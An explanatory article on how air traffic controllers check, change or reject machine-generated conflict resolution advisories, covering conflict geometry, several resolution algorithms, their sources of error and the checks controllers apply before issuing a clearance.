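# How air traffic controllers check and apply machine-generated conflict resolutions

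## What is a conflict resolution advisory, and where does the controller stand between it and the aircraft?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them towards their destinations in good order. Licensed controllers on the ground watch traffic on a radar display, work out where two aircraft will come too close, and instruct the pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Controllers call a predicted breach of the required distance a conflict, and an actual breach a loss of separation.

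A conflict resolution advisory (from here on, an advisory) is a specific action that ground software proposes to the controller to resolve a conflict. It might be to turn one aircraft 10 degrees left or to stop another's climb at a lower level. The controller accepts, changes or rejects the advisory. Pilots never see it, only the controller's instruction, for which the controller is responsible.

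In 1991 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs and regulates American air traffic control, used a simulation to time how long en-route controllers took to notice, read and respond to a single computed resolution. *Human factors evaluation of conflict resolution advisories* (2013) describes a later FAA simulation in which twelve working controllers tried software designed to propose a solution to a potential conflict as soon as they began to enter a clearance.

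### Sectors, distances and clearances

Control centres divide their airspace into sectors, which have fixed horizontal borders and usually a floor and a ceiling. Two controllers commonly share a busy sector. The executive controller (elsewhere "tactical" or "radar" controller) talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors where, and at what level, each aircraft will cross the border, preferably so that conflicts never enter the sector. American centres have much the same arrangement, but call the two roles the radar position and the radar associate position. Each tool belongs to one of the two positions. At the time of the 2013 simulation, American controllers had their conflict prediction tool at the associate position, and the FAA planned to bring such functions to the radar position.

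In en-route radar airspace, aircraft must typically be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners may therefore cross directly above one another with 1,000 feet between them, and a loss of separation occurs only when both distances fall short at once. Aircraft need more room where controllers know their positions less precisely. For oceanic airspace beyond the reach of land radar, the FAA's *Advanced Technologies & Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)* lists reduced standards of 23 nautical miles between aircraft flying side by side and 20 between aircraft flying nose to tail.

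*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Trainees learn to ensure separation, which means issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Good controllers do this rather than aim for the minimum separation. Suppose a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft that is crossing their path. The course teaches trainees to clear the climb to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and continue it later. This is more cautious than clearing the whole climb and watching the gap, ready to step in, because the aircraft stay apart even if the radio fails in between.

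Controllers usually give clearances by voice. The controller says the callsign and the instruction, the pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes, because if nobody catches a wrong readback, the pilot will follow an instruction the controller didn't give. Controllers can also send a clearance by data link, as a text message that the crew answers with a standard response. Data link is particularly useful over the ocean, where the FAA system also has an interface for radio operators who relay messages to aircraft without the equipment. The controller also has to enter the clearance into the ground system, because the software that predicts where the aircraft will be needs the level the pilot is actually climbing to.

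### Four kinds of machine output

Several kinds of software warn that aircraft are getting too close or propose what to do about it, and news reports confuse them. They differ in how far ahead they predict and who receives the result.

| Output | Looks ahead | Goes to | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-management proposal | Hours or longer | Traffic managers | A change of route or timing to relieve congestion |
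| Medium-term conflict detection | Typically up to about 20 minutes | Planning and executive controllers | A pair of aircraft and the predicted distance between them |
| Short-term conflict alert | About 2 minutes | The controller | A warning, normally without a remedy |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Less than a minute or so | The pilots | An instruction to climb or descend |

In flow management, traffic managers adjust routes and departure times so that no sector or airport receives more flights than it can handle. The FAA's SMART software, which went into limited use around Washington in September 2026, is a flow management tool. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes planning from hours to weeks ahead, and the supplier's chief executive stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers still keep the aircraft separated.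 Official descriptions can make flow management sound like a conflict resolution advisory. According to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, the American transport secretary, Sean Duffy, spoke of a controller who gets a notice to alter one flight path slightly, an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict. That far ahead, the flight may be several sectors away or still at the gate, and the controller who will have to separate it from other aircraft may not have come on shift.

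Medium-term conflict detection works on pairs of aircraft. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the American en-route version predicts each flight's trajectory from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks. It then compares the trajectories with one another and with restricted airspace. For each pair whose predicted trajectories come too close, such tools generally give the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two aircraft will reach if both continue as predicted. Controllers can also run a trial plan, in which they enter a proposed change and the software computes whether it would produce a new conflict.

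The short-term conflict alert is a last, ground-based warning that relies mainly on surveillance data. Its designers limit the look-ahead to around two minutes because a longer one would produce too many false alarms. When the alert triggers, the data labels of the two aircraft flash on the controller's screen. The controller has to find the remedy and will normally choose a turn, because the collision avoidance equipment on board uses climbs and descents, which a turn cannot contradict.

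That equipment is the final layer of protection. Transponders on nearby aircraft exchange signals, and if a collision threatens, the equipment instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to FlightGlobal, this happens between 25 seconds and one minute before the potential collision. The controller normally gets the ground alert well before then, though in some geometries the ground and cockpit alerts go off almost together.

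It is dangerous for a controller and an aircraft's collision avoidance system to issue instructions at almost the same time, because the instructions can conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 converged at the same level over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone during maintenance that had degraded his conflict alert, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system displayed an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's displayed an instruction to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Had both crews followed the same source, the aircraft would very probably have missed. The controller's screen did not show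 the instructions displayed in either cockpit, and the rules of the time did not establish clearly enough which instruction took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision avoidance system even when it contradicts the controller. Once they report its instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until they are clear of the conflict.

The software shows a conflict resolution advisory only to the controller, so pilots do not receive orders from an additional source. Like medium-term detection, an advisory comes minutes before the predicted conflict, but it also proposes a solution. Suppose two airliners at the same level on crossing tracks are predicted to pass 3 nautical miles apart in nine minutes. Detection software displays the pair, the time and the distance. The controller then has to work out a solution, perhaps a small turn that takes the later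 aircraft further behind the earlier one, or a descent if the level below is free. With an advisory, the display would also include a solution, such as turning the later aircraft 5 degrees left to increase the minimum distance to more than 7 miles. In the sections that follow, "checking" means the controller's judgement of whether that turn leads towards a third aircraft, or into the next sector before anyone there has agreed to it.

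### What tools in service do

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. They said that current tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take." Most of them work for NATS, and all of them work on Project Bluebird, a British research project that builds AI agents to control simulated traffic. A wide gap between current and future tools helps their argument, and their claim may not hold elsewhere.

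In American en-route control, the FAA order on decision support tells controllers to evaluate each predicted conflict and determine a solution themselves. They should consider more direct routes, other altitudes, restrictions they could lift, and the effect on surrounding traffic. Trial planning tests a solution the controller has already thought of. Where controllers use a conflict probe (software that tests trajectories for conflicts), they must assume that its separation calculations are accurate, but resolving the conflict is still their job, according to FAA text reposted by PointSixtyFive.

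The oceanic system's probe looks two hours ahead. The controller probably tries a clearance and the software tests it, since the FAA's list of the system's capabilities includes conflict probing and trial probing but no resolution advice. The FAA's *ATOP Operational View* is less clear. It describes the controller probing the system for a conflict-free clearance and then issuing it to the crew, which could mean that the software finds the clearance.

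According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the current aids at the agency's Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, only detect conflicts. Their planned successor, ARGOS, would propose solutions but was not yet in operation when Carvell and colleagues wrote. Other European work was still in trials when its developers described it. Unmanned Airspace reports an experiment in which eight experienced controllers separated simulated traffic, first with conflict detection and resolution software alone and then with added advisories from an AI trained on the decisions of real controllers.

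Newer evidence supports this. The Straits Times' *New AI tool being developed to automate air traffic control services* describes a tool that Singapore was developing in February 2026. The tool counts down the safe gap between two departures, which ranges from 60 to 180 seconds depending on the aircraft types. It supports the decision about when to release the second aircraft, but does not resolve conflicts in the air. That summer, NATS (2026) showed Bluebird to visiting European automation specialists in its research laboratory, as part of a programme about how prototypes might one day reach operations.

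The sentence as Carvell and colleagues wrote it has one clear exception. American controllers have had machine-generated speed advisories since September 2014. *Measuring Performance of Initial Ground-based Interval Management* (Lascara, Weitz and colleagues, 2017) studied the first sites. The software schedules when each arriving aircraft should pass a given point. If the aircraft is going to miss its time, the software suggests an airspeed to correct the error, which the controller can accept by pressing a button. Judging by the copy in Angle of Attack's *Speed Advisory*, the FAA glossary still has an entry for these advisories. Because they are for arrival timing and not conflicts, the claim still holds if it is limited to conflict resolution.

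The speed advisories provide the nearest thing to an everyday record of controllers handling machine proposals. On flights into Phoenix between January 2015 and June 2016, 80.1% of aircraft with an accepted advisory reached the first scheduled point within 30 seconds of the planned time, compared with 57.5% when an advisory was available but the controller did not accept it. This difference is weaker evidence for the software than it seems, because controllers chose which advisories to accept and may well have taken the easy ones. About a tenth of the aircraft with an accepted speed still appeared to be steered off their path and back again, which suggests that the speed change alone was not enough. Some controllers reported advised speeds outside the range they were comfortable assigning, and in such cases they might first turn the aircraft to use up time and then give it a speed. Lascara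 and colleagues also point out that the log records only the button press, so the audio tapes would be needed to show whether the controller passed the speed on to the pilots.

Some tools also fall between testing a solution and proposing one. *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, describes "what-if" and "what-else" functions. A what-if function tests a clearance the controller is considering. A what-else function shows which other clearances are free of conflict before the controller has picked one. It doesn't recommend a particular clearance, but it narrows the choice, and in the trials it proved especially important in dense traffic. The NATS claim is weaker if this counts as a suggestion than if only a single recommended action does.

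It is hard to confirm a statement about every operational system in the world from American, Maastricht and Singaporean evidence. That evidence does not settle the question for China, Japan or iTEC, a system that NATS uses and continues to develop. The safest conclusion is that conflict resolution advisories are well established in simulation, but that the publicly described control rooms considered here do not use them in daily work.

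### Responsible for someone else's solution

In the *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, written for the FAA, Woroch and Zingale (2019) assume that decision support tools are "typically not 100% accurate or reliable" but can still be useful. How useful they are depends partly on the controller, and research on this repeatedly uses three terms. Workload is the mental effort that the traffic and the tools demand of a controller, relative to what the controller can give at the time. Trust is the controller's willingness to rely on a tool without redoing its work, and it is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability in the current situation. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a tool that has usually been right.

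A controller who solves a conflict unaided does much of the checking while working out the solution. Before deciding to descend the second aircraft, she has already looked at what is flying below it, remembered that the crew asked for a smoother level, and thought about when the next sector's controller will want it. When an advisory proposes the same descent, she has not made these checks. She can make them herself, which takes time and attention the advisory was supposed to save, or she can approve the advisory after a quick look and hope that the software accounted for everything she would have. Either way, she gives the instruction and is responsible for the aircraft that follow it.

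## How does software work out a resolution, and how can it be wrong?

Most programs that produce advisories follow roughly the same steps. The software first predicts trajectories and computes the CPA for each pair of aircraft, as medium-term conflict detection does. For a pair in conflict, it generates manoeuvres that might keep them apart, tests each one against the other traffic, ranks those that pass, and displays one or more to the controller. The methods differ mainly in how they generate and rank the manoeuvres. All of them need some prediction of where the aircraft will go, and most errors start in that prediction.

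### Predicting how close two aircraft will come

The simplest prediction assumes that both aircraft keep their present speed and direction. Let Δp be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and Δv its relative velocity. After a time t, the relative position is Δp + tΔv. The square of its length is a quadratic in t, and setting the derivative to zero gives the time to the CPA:

t = −(Δp · Δv) / |Δv|²

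The dot means multiplying the matching components and adding the results. The distance between the aircraft at that time is:

d = |Δp + tΔv|

*Solution space path planning* (2026), which presents a route-planning algorithm for en-route control, uses this formula and defines a conflict as d being less than 5 nautical miles. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. If they have the same speed and direction, Δv is zero and the distance between them never changes.

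Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. A is flying east, 40 miles from the crossing point, and B is flying north, 44 miles from it. Relative to A, B is 40 miles to the east and 44 miles to the south, and moves 8 miles west and 8 miles north every minute. The time to the CPA is (40 × 8 + 44 × 8) / (8² + 8²), which is 5.25 minutes. By then A is 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are 2.8 miles apart.

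Turning B left, so that it passes behind A, increases the distance. The figures below assume that B turns instantly and that both aircraft hold their speed.

| Left turn by B | Minimum distance if B turns at once | Minimum distance if B turns one minute late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 miles | 2.8 miles |
| 5 degrees | 5.4 miles | 4.9 miles |
| 8 degrees | 7.0 miles | 6.2 miles |
| 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | 7.0 miles |

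A 5-degree turn resolves the conflict with 0.4 miles to spare. If B starts the turn a minute late, the aircraft lose separation because the new course has less time to take effect. A correctly computed advisory can therefore be unsafe if the aircraft doesn't follow it on time. A 10-degree turn would keep the aircraft separated despite the delay, but it would take B further off its route.

Real aircraft also climb and descend, so the software has to combine horizontal and vertical distances. A vertical distance of 500 feet is only 0.08 nautical miles, so it would hardly count in an ordinary three-dimensional distance. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) instead treats 1,000 feet as equal to 5 miles and adds the two distances.

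### One advisory from start to finish

The tool that Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe is part of AWARE, a European project to build an AI assistant for controllers. The tool uses fixed rules and no machine learning, and it stores the reason for each decision so that the assistant can explain it. It looks 15 minutes ahead and flags conflicts, as well as pairs of aircraft that will pass within 10 miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet of vertical separation, because controllers like to know about those too.

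From ten minutes before the CPA, the tool generates manoeuvres for both aircraft in a conflict. An aircraft might climb early to its planned cruising level, fly direct to a later waypoint (a named point on its route), delay a climb or descent, level off partway, or change level by 1,000 or 2,000 feet. The tool doesn't generate heading or speed changes, so it could not propose the 5-degree turn in the example.

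It then tests each manoeuvre three times, as if the aircraft started it immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. A manoeuvre counts as conflict-free only if all three tests show no conflict. After 30 seconds the result expires and the tool calculates again. The 5-degree turn would pass this test, with minimum distances of 5.4, 5.3 and 5.2 miles. It would fail only if B took more than about 50 seconds to start turning.

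A decision tree ranks the remaining manoeuvres. The highest-ranked create no later problem and need no second clearance to bring the aircraft back to its route. The next criteria, in order, are savings in distance and fuel, small changes of level, moving the aircraft that is farther from the closest point of approach (CPA), and skipping as few waypoints as possible.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues tested the tool on recorded flights from July 2025, after changing some entry times to create conflicts. In one case, an aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet while another descended towards the same level, and the two were going to pass 1.5 miles apart in two minutes. The tool tried nine manoeuvres and rejected seven, six of them because of a third aircraft at 38,000 feet. The other two were direct routes for the cruising aircraft, and the tool gave the top rank to the one that skipped fewer waypoints.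 The whole process took one or two seconds on a modest computer.

Both direct routes led into the next sector, so the controller would have had to agree the change with a colleague there, with two minutes left. A heading might have avoided that. When a tool ranks an option first, it has compared that option only with the others in its own list.

### What each method optimises and leaves out

*Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control*, by Erzberger at NASA, describes a similar loop with a much longer list. Erzberger designed the algorithm to send new trajectories to aircraft by data link without a controller's approval, so it had to handle every kind of conflict that controllers do. The algorithm first identifies the type of conflict, such as a cruising aircraft against a climbing one. The type determines which aircraft should move first and which manoeuvres to try. For two cruising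 aircraft, it tries new levels for one and then the other, then detours to the side, then speed changes.

For each trial, the software computes a full trajectory from models of the aircraft type and the winds, and compares it with the trajectories of all other aircraft in the area. It accepts the first trajectory that stays free of conflict for 12 minutes. The list for two cruising aircraft has up to 86 trials, but the software usually finds a resolution in fewer than five. It normally starts 8 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, because earlier predictions produce too many false alarms. If no trial works, it tries again every two minutes, and a separate backup system takes over if time runs out.

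The algorithm is designed to keep delays and deviations small. It tries level changes before turns because level changes caused less delay in simulation, although some controllers prefer turns. It excludes manoeuvres that move both aircraft at once and most combinations of turn, climb and speed change.

To find the smallest sufficient turn, Erzberger treats aircraft A as stationary and draws a circle around it with the required distance as its radius. Aircraft B then needs a course that just touches the circle. This gives the least delay if both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, turns are instant and there is no wind. He warns that any violation of these assumptions "may cause loss of separation", so the algorithm aims for 7 miles instead of 5. In the example, B would turn about 8 degrees. If it turned a minute late, it would still pass 6.2 miles from A.

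Real conflicts often didn't fit the assumptions, so many of these turns failed in simulation. Erzberger therefore added a method that sends one aircraft on a detour to delay it by a set time, perhaps a minute. The delay doesn't guarantee any particular distance between the aircraft, so the algorithm uses the trial loop to check whether it is enough.

In simulations based on a day of traffic at the Cleveland centre, the algorithm resolved every conflict except some between aircraft arriving at the same point, even at about three times the real traffic. In *Automated Conflict Resolution*, Kupfer, Farley and colleagues later tested a version that computes up to six solutions and picks the one with the least delay. It resolved every conflict in nine simulations covering three American centres. However, these nine simulations had no wind effects, no errors in the predicted trajectories and no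 delay from pilots or data link. They are good evidence that a resolution usually existed and that the search could find it, but weak evidence that real aircraft would have stayed apart.

Force-field methods treat aircraft somewhat like charged particles that repel each other, rather than using a list of manoeuvres. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026), a study of electric aircraft, uses a version called Modified Voltage Potential. This method computes the smallest change of velocity that removes the conflict, and adds the changes together if an aircraft has several conflicts at once. After passing the closest point of approach (CPA), the aircraft returns to its original velocity, provided that doesn't create a new conflict.

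This method keeps deviations small and needs very little computing. In the example, if only B manoeuvres, it turns about 2 degrees left and slows by about 17 knots. The minimum distance would then be exactly 5 miles, which leaves no margin. The clearance would also be odd to give by radio, since controllers normally use headings in steps of 5 degrees. The geometry doesn't include sector borders or agreed levels. When two conflicts require opposite changes to an aircraft's path, the changes can partly cancel out.

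Software can also learn from what controllers have done. This is useful because, as Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, controllers expect tidy headings and familiar patterns, and such preferences are very hard to write into a formula. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) aims to learn how to generate feasible trajectories in dense traffic, instead of designing a conflict resolver by hand. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists conflict solvers that learn from controllers' preferences or demonstrations, and the European project MAHALO built such models for individual controllers.

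These models are optimised to imitate human solutions, which does not guarantee separation. A manoeuvre that worked before may lead towards a third aircraft in today's traffic, so the software still has to test the result. Recordings also contain few examples of rare conflicts, where a controller might need the most help.

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly controls simulated traffic and gradually favours the actions that earn a higher score. Brittain and Wei, in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), used this method to keep aircraft apart with speed changes alone. Once trained, such a program can choose an action quickly because it does not need to compute future trajectories.

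The software optimises a score that its designers write. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) take points away for leaving the route, for giving instructions too often, and for a predicted minimum distance close to or below 5 miles. They compute that distance as if no further instruction followed, so the score rewards something close to ensuring separation. They found that most earlier studies left out climbs and descents, and often the number of clearances. One of the more realistic studies penalised only actual losses of separation, which allows plans that no controller would call safe.

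Their own test was still easy compared with real traffic, with two aircraft at one level in an artificial sector. The program learned to make turns of 10 degrees, and the software merged repeated turns into one instruction, such as a right turn of 70 degrees. There was one loss of separation in 100 runs, which is far too many for such a test, although a program that learned to choose directly among turns of up to 90 degrees had nine. The program also gave an average of 81 instructions per run of at most half an hour, which would be very heavy radio traffic for two aircraft. Kent and colleagues point out that it is also hard to verify or explain what such a program has learned.

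The agent Mallard combines rules that controllers would recognise with a search and a simulator from Project Bluebird. It is designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes, with an extra lane 3.5 miles to each side. If two aircraft are flying towards each other on the same route, Mallard can move them to opposite side lanes, 7 miles apart. Each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between them.

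Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic. The simulations vary the wind and include slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact with any aircraft. Mallard takes the earliest conflict and tries a ranked list of strategies, such as a lane change, a descent or a climb. After each change it simulates the whole sector again. If the change causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too, with at most three changes in a row. If that fails, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy. It accepts the first plan that keeps all aircraft apart in every simulation. If it finds no such plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

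Mallard looks for a simple plan that is safe in simulation, not the best possible one, so it may miss a slightly shorter route. It also ties later instructions to events rather than clock times. For instance, an aircraft returns to its route once it has passed the other one, so a delay changes when this step happens but doesn't make it wrong. The design doesn't cover severe weather or airspace without fixed routes, and it may not cope with very dense traffic. Mallard accounts for the widest range of errors among the methods compared here, but the evidence for it is among the most limited, consisting so far of walkthroughs with British controllers and early tests on a few simple scenarios.

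### Where the errors come from

Wind changes an aircraft's speed over the ground. If B flies 10 knots faster than predicted, the 5-degree turn gives 4.9 miles of separation instead of 5.4, even if B turns at once. Nine controllers gave Pérez-Castán and colleagues feedback on the AWARE tool after experiments at Malmö in November 2025. They said that infrequent weather updates often make predictions wrong. They correct for this by looking at the ground speed on the radar.

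Climb rates are even harder to predict because they depend on the aircraft's weight and how the crew flies it, and the ground software usually has to estimate both. Only about a third of the conflicts in Erzberger's simulation were between two aircraft in steady cruise, so this uncertainty affects most conflicts. His algorithm moves a cruising aircraft by at least 2,000 feet, instead of 1,000, when the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

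The software may also lack information about what a pilot intends to do. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) explains that predictions from current position and velocity can miss conflicts that arise when an aircraft makes a planned turn, climb or speed change. Including planned movements in the prediction helps if the plan is correct. If a controller has cleared an aircraft direct to a later waypoint and hasn't entered this in the system, the software will test its advisories against a route the aircraft is no longer flying. The AWARE tool has no data on where a descent will begin, so it stops proposing climbs once an aircraft has flown three quarters of its route. This rule will sometimes allow a climb just before the descent begins, and sometimes rule one out while the aircraft still has far to cruise.

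Pilot delay is only part of the time between an advisory and the start of the turn. The controller first has to read and check the advisory and find a gap on the frequency. The 30 seconds that the AWARE tool allows may be enough in a quiet sector but not in a busy one, where advisories would be most useful.

Local rules are often missing from the software. The controllers at Malmö described neighbouring sectors that require 3, 5, 8, 10 or 20 miles between aircraft, and informal arrangements that nobody has written down. The 10-degree turn in the example leaves the aircraft 8 miles apart, which is more than enough in a 5-mile sector but too close if they are still at that distance when they cross into a 10-mile sector. To the controllers, the tool seemed to contain only the formal separation rules.

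A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can cause another. Testing against all traffic catches many of these knock-on conflicts, but only among aircraft the software has data for, and only as far ahead as it predicts. They become more common as traffic grows. In Erzberger's simulation of real traffic, knock-on conflicts ruled out 0.8 trial manoeuvres per en-route conflict, and about 2 when traffic was doubled. For aircraft arriving at the same point, the figure rose from 3.5 to 8. The AWARE tool resolves each pair separately, so it doesn't search for a single solution when an aircraft has several conflicts at once.

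All of this data goes out of date. British en-route radar updates every 6 seconds, and an aircraft at 480 knots flies 0.8 miles in that time. Software can allow for this by projecting the aircraft's position forward. An advisory that stays on the screen while the situation changes is a bigger problem, because after 30 seconds both aircraft have flown another 4 miles and another controller may have cleared a third aircraft to climb.

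These errors can occur together. If B flies 10 knots too fast and also turns a minute late, the 5-degree turn leaves only 4.3 miles, while the 10-degree turn still leaves 6.5. Buffers are meant to cover such errors. The controllers at Malmö considered an extra 2 to 5 miles appropriate in en-route sectors, which is at least as much as Erzberger's 2 miles. A larger buffer protects against more errors, but it also lengthens detours and rules out manoeuvres that would have worked.

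## What does a controller check before accepting, changing or rejecting an advisory?

The controller has to look for such errors in the short time before the advisory goes out of date or the aircraft get too close. Controllers already make most of these checks when they solve a conflict themselves.

### How controllers solve conflicts themselves

*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) presents two flowcharts of how executive controllers think, one for detecting conflicts and one for resolving them. The researchers watched two controllers on duty at the Maastricht centre for two hours each, and discussed their thinking with them when the traffic allowed. They also drew on earlier research, particularly a 1999 EUROCONTROL task analysis based on five European centres. The charts show the most common order of steps, but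 the order varies between controllers and situations. They are an informed description of one centre rather than a measurement, and the team still planned to test them in an experiment.

In the detection chart, the controller considers one pair of aircraft at a time. She first compares the levels shown on their data labels. If the aircraft are at different levels and neither will pass through the other's, there is no conflict. Otherwise, she checks whether their tracks converge. She compares speeds only if they do, to see whether both aircraft will reach the crossing at about the same time. This order saves effort because she can compare levels at a glance, while speeds take more thought. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder to judge because their ground speed changes with height and they pass through the levels of many other aircraft.

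In the resolution chart, the controller first decides whether to act now. A conflict that is still far away may disappear as the wind changes or other aircraft get new clearances, so she may wait and look again later. When she is busy, she will usually act at once, because waiting means she must keep watching the pair of aircraft. She then recalls a standard solution for that kind of conflict or, less often, works out a new one. If the solution is acceptable, she issues the clearance and goes back to monitoring; otherwise, she looks for another.

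Neither chart includes an advisory. In the resolution chart, an advisory would replace the step of finding a solution, and the controller would go straight to judging whether the advisory is acceptable. If the software detected the conflict before she did, she also has to go through the detection steps and decide whether anything needs doing yet.

### The checks in order

The controller first checks that the conflict is real, using levels, tracks and speeds as in the detection chart. For instance, the software may have predicted that a fast-climbing aircraft will reach the level of another aircraft above it, even though the climbing aircraft is cleared only to a much lower level. Maastricht controllers know this problem from short-term conflict alerts. The controller then doesn't need the advisory, but she still needs to watch that the aircraft stops climbing at its cleared level.

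If the conflict is real, the controller considers whether the proposed action solves it with enough margin. Suppose the advisory for the earlier example, in which two airliners cross at right angles, is to turn B 10 degrees left, giving a predicted minimum distance of 8 miles. Whether that is enough depends on how much she trusts the prediction, and controllers often increase their buffers when traffic is heavy or complex. She can also use the crossing angle as a rough check on whether the advisory is plausible. Controllers regard right-angle crossings as easy conflicts and usually send the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Aircraft on nearly parallel tracks often need a larger turn, so an advisory to turn 5 degrees is less plausible there.

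She then looks for other aircraft along the new path. By the time B passes A, B will be almost 7 miles west of its route and will still have to fly back. The software has normally tested the turn against the other traffic, but not against clearances she is still planning to give, such as a climb that takes a third aircraft through B's level.

The action also has to fit the sector and the aircraft. B has to enter the next sector at an agreed level and place, and a heading usually requires a second clearance to bring the aircraft back to its route. De Rooij and colleagues report that controllers often prefer an intermediate level closer to the agreed exit level, or a shortcut to a later point on the route. They rarely use speed changes, because airliners in cruise have little room to fly faster or slower. *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2019) is a human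 performance report on seven simulation exercises with conflict detection and resolution tools. It calls for the tools' suggestions near airports to respect the landing order and the lowest altitude at which controllers may direct aircraft by radar. Until the software does so, the controller has to check both.

Next she checks whether there is enough time. In an exercise in Prague in April 2019, controllers tried routing aircraft around a conflict by adding a point to their route. The controller had to enter the change, perhaps after testing several versions. If the aircraft was still in the previous sector, the controller there had to assess it too. The crew then had to assess it, enter it in their flight computer and reply. SESAR Joint Undertaking's report therefore recommends this kind of clearance only when there is plenty of time before the conflict. In the example, the 10-degree turn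 keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart only if B starts it within about three minutes.

Finally, the controller considers whether the solution would still work if the pilot responded slowly, since some actions tolerate delay better than others. If she clears a climb in two steps, as British trainees learn to do, a slow pilot stays lower for longer. If she has already cleared the whole climb and the advisory is to stop it early, the same delay could take the aircraft through the level where it should have stopped. When a delay would make the solution fail, she might keep the manoeuvre but make it larger, as with the 5-degree turn that fails when B starts it a minute late.

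A controller probably doesn't make all of these checks separately each time. Many conflicts are routine, and she may recognise a good solution at a glance. De Rooij and colleagues also note that busy controllers tend to take the first satisfactory solution they see. That could easily be the advisory on the screen, so controllers may well check least when traffic is heaviest.

If the controller changes an advisory, the software's test no longer applies, so she has to test the new version. If she rejects it, she still has to solve the conflict, with less time than she had when the advisory appeared.

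### Display aids for checking

At Maastricht, controllers can select two aircraft and use a tool called VERA (verification and advice) to see the time to their closest point of approach, how far apart they will be then, and where each will be. VERA projects both aircraft along their current tracks and ignores their levels. The display also draws a line in front of each aircraft, which normally shows where it will be in one minute. Controllers can lengthen these lines to two, four or eight minutes. At 480 knots, an eight-minute line is 64 miles long, so two lines give a quick impression of where the aircraft will meet.

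A separate alert at Maastricht predicts each aircraft's path from its cleared route instead of its current track. It marks the labels of two aircraft when it predicts a loss of separation within six minutes. If one of them is due to turn at a waypoint in three minutes, the alert accounts for the turn, unlike VERA. Controllers can use the same prediction for what-if probes of other levels and headings. The clearance menu also marks headings and levels that would lead to a loss of separation within two minutes, but an unmarked value may still lead to one later.

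Under SESAR's project, French controllers tested a what-if probe together with a medium-term conflict detection tool. The detection tool considered only stable parts of a flight, such as level cruise, because including climbs and descents produced too many false alarms. Controllers were supposed to find conflicts in these phases by probing each climb or descent before clearing it. If they cleared a climb without probing it, the detection tool would not warn them of a conflict during that climb.

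Controllers in the exercise liked seeing the minimum horizontal distance from each conflicting aircraft because it helped them quickly judge how serious a conflict was. The probe could not test a direct route and a new level together, although controllers often give both to the same aircraft. In bad weather, when several aircraft were flying on headings, the detection tool became useless because it had no information about how they would return to their routes. An advisory based on the same trajectory prediction would be just as unreliable, and a controller who knows why can discount it.

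The Italian air traffic provider ENAV tested two conflict detection tools and a what-if function in an en-route simulation from 15 to 17 May 2019. The controllers said that the tools gave them only limited support, and their workload did not fall significantly. But they were using an unfamiliar workstation, which ENAV was not trying to test, and the team adjusted the tools' look-ahead time to compensate for some of the difficulties. After only three days under these conditions, it is impossible to tell whether the tools were poor or the controllers had too little practice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's report recommends more training and further tuning.

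Information about conflicts and solutions also changed rapidly in these exercises. That makes checking harder, since a controller may assess one solution, look away to examine a third aircraft, and find a different solution when she looks back. The report recommends making the detected conflicts and proposed solutions more stable. Some delay in replacing an advisory would help, unless the displayed one has become unsafe.

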